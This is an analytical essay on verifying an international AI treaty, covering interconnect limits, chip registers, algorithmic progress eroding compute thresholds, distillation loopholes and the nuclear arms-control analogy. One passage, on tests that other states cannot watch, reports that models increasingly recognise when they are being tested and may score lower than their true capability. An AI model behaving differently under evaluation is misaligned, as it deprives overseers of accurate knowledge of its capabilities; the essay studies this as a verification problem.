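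Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers, each with two older Nvidia chips. Training sent about 1 GB per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 KB per second sent when answering text requests. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 MB per second, with peaks of 700 KB per second. A training method designed to communicate rarely cut total traffic by about 99 per cent, but the servers still exchanged bursts of at least 150 MB per second, which the monitor detected.

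The test was very small, using only four chips. The monitoring software also ran on the machines it was checking, so their owner could easily have faked the results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that some kinds of training, which they did not test, may need little traffic. One is reinforcement learning, where most of the work is running the model on many tasks so that it can learn from the results. Another is training that changes only a small share of the weights.

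Satellites cannot see a cable inside a building, so inspectors would have to check the links and leave cameras to watch them between visits. Scher and Thiergart also consider putting each group inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case it contains a hidden transmitter. These arrangements are closer to the differences START allowed inside and underneath a bomber than to the fairing on a B-52's wing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring a whole cluster at one point, the connection between the data centre and the outside world.

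The limit is easy to install and to undo. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates both removing the links and fitting devices to slow them as measures that governments could introduce securely with a year's preparation. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups of 128. If the owner had to rewire every group and had ten crews that could each rewire one a day, the work would take 78 days. Other states would have that long to respond after a camera recorded the first crew.

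The limit as proposed would also block ordinary work, since loading Llama 3.1 into a group of chips at one megabit per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that opens a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. But the owner could use the same switch to lift the limit in minutes. It might be better to have a server trusted by the verifier check each model before passing it to the chips, an arrangement Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention. The limit would be harder to reverse if manufacturers built it into the chips, as in an earlier proposal that Scher and Thiergart drew on, but this would not cover chips already in use.

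Even a limit that nobody tampers with does not stop training inside a group. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 H100s, running with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would perform 10²⁴ operations in 117 days. A group of 128 would take about 91 days, and every group on the site could do this separately. Each group would reach the draft's limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model in about nine days.

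The same group would need about 250 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Slow links could therefore exempt a site from a rule with a high threshold, but not from the draft treaty's strict one. Smaller groups would help, since 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would make large models slower and more expensive to run. Llama 3.1 does not fit on a server with eight H100s unless the operator compresses it.

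Newer methods of training AI across many small sites weaken limits based on cluster size or links. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) therefore recommends registering clusters by memory as well as computing speed.

### Concealment, spare chips and empty halls

The draft treaty copies the ban on "deliberate concealment measures" almost word for word from the nuclear treaties. The obvious breach would be to hide a large data centre's cooling equipment or power lines. But a company might put its cooling units under a roof to reduce noise, just as the US Air Force put shelters over Minuteman silos to keep out the weather. SALT I allowed existing construction practices to continue, and an AI agreement would need either a similar exception or a list of equipment that must stay visible.

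The ban on interfering with national technical means is harder to transfer. In SALT it protected satellites, which each side could easily leave alone. The draft's definition also includes "cyber" and "signals" capabilities (computer espionage and the interception of communications). Under a literal reading, a state that blocked a foreign intelligence agency from hacking its data centres might be interfering with verification. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about which kinds of espionage are lawful. Few would accept a duty to leave their networks open, especially if those networks held valuable models.

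Spare chips are more dangerous than spare missiles were, because a missile was of little use without a silo, while a chip's owner can install it in any building with enough power and cooling. Spare chips are also harder to find. A chip in a box uses no electricity and gives off no heat, so a warehouse holding 100,000 of them could look like any other warehouse.

The draft therefore has to count the chips themselves. Its definition of a covered cluster apparently includes chips that are not plugged in. Owners must register the serial number of each chip that has one, may not destroy chips without oversight, and need permission to reuse parts from broken chips. One unlisted chip in a large cluster would be evidence of a violation, as a mobile missile with an unlisted identifier would have been under START.

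Smaller groups of chips can stay outside the monitored sites, but their owners are not allowed to combine them or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring. States would have to track chip sales to enforce this, because a group of 16 chips is easy to move and has no visible signature.

The first register would probably have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough to fill one to ten sites like the one in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten point out, however, that if states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

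The draft also guards against a state that obeys the rules while preparing to leave. The United States and China, which would jointly govern the agreement, could cap each year's chip production at what was needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but they would need both governments' consent to sell the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner has left the agreement.

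SALT II's ban on rapid reload suggests another rule, a limit on halls that are empty but ready for chips. Satellite images could help verifiers enforce it by letting them compare a site's cooling equipment with its entry in the register. A site with 100 MW of cooling and 10,000 registered H100s, which need about 10 MW, would have room for roughly 90,000 more. Companies often finish buildings before their chips arrive, so the rule would need an allowance like the "normal deployment requirements" that SALT II used for missiles stored at launch sites.

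For each size of cluster, Scher and colleagues rate how much different methods would help one state check another's declarations.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No use | No use |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No use | No use | No use |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
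| Supply and sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Inspectors need a reason to visit a particular building, and for small clusters they would rely heavily on sales records to provide one. These clusters would also take the longest to register. According to the draft's appendix, registering the smallest would take until the second year, past the 120-day deadline.

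Inspectors could also run out of time if there were too many sites. The draft would let the technical body order a state to move its chips into fewer buildings, and Baker suggests authorising only a limited number of data centres for the most advanced chips. Concentrating chips would make the sites easier to inspect, but also easier to disable in a conflict. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, because it would deter a state from breaking out of the agreement, but a government worried about attack might see it as a reason to refuse.

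If one state suspected a hidden data centre in another, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours of approval. But approval would require consensus in the Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Standing Consultative Commission could deadlock in the same way, but the SALT agreements relied on satellite observation, which did not require anyone's permission.

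## Where AI proxies come apart from capability

The number of warheads agreed for a missile under START could stay in use for years because the missile changed little. By 1979 the Minuteman III had flown with seven warheads, and it lacked the throw-weight to carry ten times as many. A state that wanted to rely on a larger load had to test the missile in flight, where others could watch.

An H100 chip also changes little after it leaves the factory. But each year developers get more capability from an hour of its use, because researchers keep finding better training methods and data. Nobody knows of a physical limit on this gain comparable to throw-weight, and foreign sensors can't detect most of the research.

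The closest nuclear parallel is the arrival of MIRVs. The Minuteman III raised the number of warheads in each converted silo from one to three, while the number of silos stayed the same. The US Air Force had to convert its silos one at a time, whereas a developer can run better training software on the chips it already has.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress usually means the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The name is slightly misleading, since better data also contributes to the fall. A widely cited 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023.

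Newer estimates are often higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by a weighted average of 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, collects published estimates for the main stage of training, with error bars that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess for all stages is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

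The estimates vary so much because researchers have few data points over long periods. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and models soon reach the top scores on most tests. Many estimates also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or researchers, and found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs together.

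A treaty that capped training compute might also slow algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. In small training runs they could account for less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as runs get larger.

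However, that experiment largely left out improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Both experiments used runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Still, their result suggests that the compute requirement could roughly halve every year even if runs got no bigger.

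### What a fixed limit allows after ten years

Suppose the requirement does halve every year and states leave the draft treaty's limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the limit then produces a model that would have needed more compute when the treaty began:

Compute needed at the start for the same capability = limit × 2^(years passed)

After five years, a permitted run is equivalent to one of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the original efficiency. After ten years it is equivalent to one of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the strictest of the proposed limits becomes as permissive as the loosest ones were at the start. Over 15 years, the length of time START was in force, the limit would loosen about 33,000-fold. The table shows how long a thousandfold loosening takes at other rates.

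| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for the requirement to halve | Time for the limit to loosen 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 1.7 years |

Limits on the capacity to run finished models would also become less restrictive over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about threefold a year.

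### An acceleration in early 2026

States could try to offset this by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule, but progress may not be steady. The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI, a leading American developer. It published loss figures for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is lower when the model predicts unseen text better.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

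Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used the compute that had been idle. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports Ord's concern and doubts it, but notes that the sample of code was small.

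OpenAI published the loss figures on 22 November, about nine months after the change began. During those months, outsiders could test the models it released but could not see the figures.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures because he wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that better prediction underlies most advances in AI. Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a proxy because it improves when training becomes more efficient.

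Pretraining loss leaves out later training, including reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki for Anthropic, another leading developer. He praised loss as a research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica reports that one of Anthropic's worries is that such a limit would lead developers to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. The 1972 freeze on launchers had a similar effect, since both sides put more warheads on the missiles they were allowed to keep.

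In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much a cap on loss would achieve. He studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. A cap could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, and he is unsure that even this holds for the leading companies' private models.

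### Capability taken from existing models

An AI developer can make a new model more capable by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. A state could not similarly increase its missiles' payload by watching a rival's missile fly. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute.

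If developers could repeat that ratio with a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the copy would need 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the draft treaty's limit. BERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not carry over. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so a limit would work better if it took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model. The draft treaty would still require inspectors to approve a run of this size, but they would have to check where the training data came from as well as the amount of compute.

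Developers can also adapt an existing model. According to Ansari, this usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. For a 10²⁵ FLOP model, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for further training of older models.

A third way around a training limit is to let a finished model run longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole because it can raise capability with no extra training compute. But running a model this way may take a lot of computing power, which would favour owners of large and probably monitored data centres.

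Copies are a harder problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training spreads many copies across many chips, and developers save more along the way. Even if a government honestly deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove that no copy remained. START inspectors could watch crews destroy a missile, which could not be restored from a copy as a deleted model can.

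Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but one small cluster can run it. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty that covers only large clusters can no longer contain it.

### Clusters too small to find

Falling compute requirements also help anyone training in secret. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and a state is willing to spend a year training it on chips running at half their peak speed. The table shows how many H100s the state would need, ignoring memory limits, which might rule out the smallest groups of chips.

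| Years from now | Requirement falls 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 1 | 32,000 | 21,000 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 64 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 260 | 1 |

At the slowest rate, the secret cluster would drop below 10,000 H100s, about the smallest size that satellites can usually find, in under three years. At the fastest rate, it would do so in about ten months and drop below the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold for monitoring within four years. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable if a single consumer chip can ever train a dangerous model.

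Missile silos had no civilian use, so a silo in the wrong place was suspicious, but companies, universities and hospitals have ordinary reasons to own AI chips. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing through legal sales and smuggling. Governments that expect a treaty might also stockpile chips or refuse to declare the ones in military data centres. Barnett suggests that small customers should rent computing power from large, visible sites instead of buying chips.

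This becomes harder the longer states wait. If businesses and armed forces come to depend on AI, states will lose far more by switching off chips that nobody can verify than they did by filling in old silos.

### Tests that other states cannot watch

States could observe each other's missile tests because the missiles flew through open sky. But a developer tests an AI model on its own computers, so other states see the results only if the developer shares them.

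Even an invited assessor can have trouble reporting what it found. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. START's negotiators had an easier task, because each side could learn a missile's throw-weight from telemetry without learning how to build the missile.

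Tests can also understate what a model can do. When a missile released ten reentry vehicles, observers knew it could carry at least ten, and they could estimate roughly how many more might fit from its throw-weight. A capability test shows only the minimum. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can currently set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that scores badly may have behaved differently because it was being tested, or may do much better after further training. A high score is more reliable evidence, and Scher suggests treating unexplained gains as a reason to investigate.

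### Lowering the limit and restricting research

Supporters of compute limits know that a fixed limit will allow more capable models over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" and recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a full vote in Parliament. Regulators could test models trained with known amounts of compute and lower the threshold when smaller runs began to produce worrying results.

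This would work for a while, but regulators would have to guess how far to cut the limit. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval is a 2- to 50-fold fall each year. After two years, keeping the draft treaty's limit equally strict could mean cutting it 4-fold, to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2,500-fold, to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One H100 running at half its peak speed can perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in nine days, so a limit that low would cover a lot of harmless work. The treaty's members would also have to agree to each cut, unless they had handed that decision to a joint body. No cut would affect models that developers had already trained.

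The other option is to slow algorithmic progress. In 1969 supporters of a ban on MIRV flight tests wanted to stop the number of warheads per missile from rising. Restrictions on AI research would aim to do the same for the capability obtained from each chip. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify them. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to help most with secret projects. At declared companies, software could search research code for forbidden methods and show inspectors only the suspicious parts. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might then invent a better method but be unable to use it on the monitored clusters, where it would make the most difference.

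Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter, which is a manageable number to watch. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a compute requirement that had been falling tenfold a year would fall only 1.3-fold a year at 10 per cent of the earlier effort. It would then take three years to halve instead of less than four months. Both the guess and the assumption of proportionality are rough, but they show why restricting research could do more for a treaty than repeatedly lowering its limit.

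Banned AI research is much harder to detect than MIRV tests would have been. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half the methods behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known technique could find every group of chips that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger and more visible cluster. AI could also make detection harder. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need chips but few human experts who might reveal it. Scher considers hidden data centres the most difficult problem and is unsure how well states could verify a research ban.

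### What an imperfect count can deter

Inspectors and auditors could at least make the count of computing power more accurate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every hour of chip time and what it was for. They argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, a slowdown would cut the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, a change so much larger than the error that it would still be detectable.

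The same audit could not enforce a strict limit on single training runs. If the audit missed 6 per cent of the chip time at a site with 100,000 H100s, the missing time would be equivalent to running 6,000 chips continuously. Running at half their peak speed for a year, 6,000 H100s could perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 90 times the draft treaty's limit.

American officials applied a standard of "adequate" verification to SALT II, under which small violations might escape notice. That standard would also work well for AI if states mainly fear that a rival will pull far ahead. At any given time, a country with a million monitored chips can do far more than a secret project with a thousand, however efficient software has become, as long as both have access to the same software.

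The standard does not suit AI well if states fear what a single model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The danger then depends on whether the model passes a certain level of capability, and a rival's larger stock of chips does not reduce it. One hidden cluster could therefore be a serious violation, even though one extra SS-18 was not.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

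Researchers who use nuclear arms control as a model for AI often acknowledge its weaknesses. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give three reasons for relying on it: the dangers are comparable in scale, nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile great powers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know its basic ideas. The record of agreements is the most useful of these reasons. Familiarity makes the comparison easier to explain but doesn't show that the comparison fits.

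Fujimoto and Benz also set out the case against it, drawing on an article by Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories, without the large physical facilities that nuclear weapons need. It also changes so fast that negotiators may finish with rules for systems that are already out of date. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished an SS-25 from an SS-20, but that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance.

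These objections differ in strength. Private ownership complicates negotiations, but governments can license and inspect companies. Small laboratories can do much of the research and run finished models, but training a leading model still takes a very large site. The speed of change is a more serious problem, though SALT had it too. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs two years after signing a freeze that didn't account for them. The most serious objection to counting rules is the lack of a physical measurement, because no inspector can yet check a model's capabilities as New START's inspectors checked how many warheads a missile carried.

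Critics of compute limits make a related argument without the nuclear comparison. Ansari quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The erosion figures support her criticism of thresholds that stay fixed, but they are weaker evidence against thresholds that states lower regularly, at least while dangerous models still need large clusters.

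Defenders of the comparison with arms control usually claim less than critics attribute to them. Barnett cites START to show that two governments that deeply distrusted each other accepted intrusive inspections. Scher cites the treaties from SALT I to New START because they banned the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring, and says in the same passage that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Baker's 2023 study also compared verification methods. None of these arguments requires the capability obtained from a chip to stay constant, although a treaty that gave each chip or data centre a permanent capability score would.

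Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI research, which states can adopt without first agreeing on what to count.
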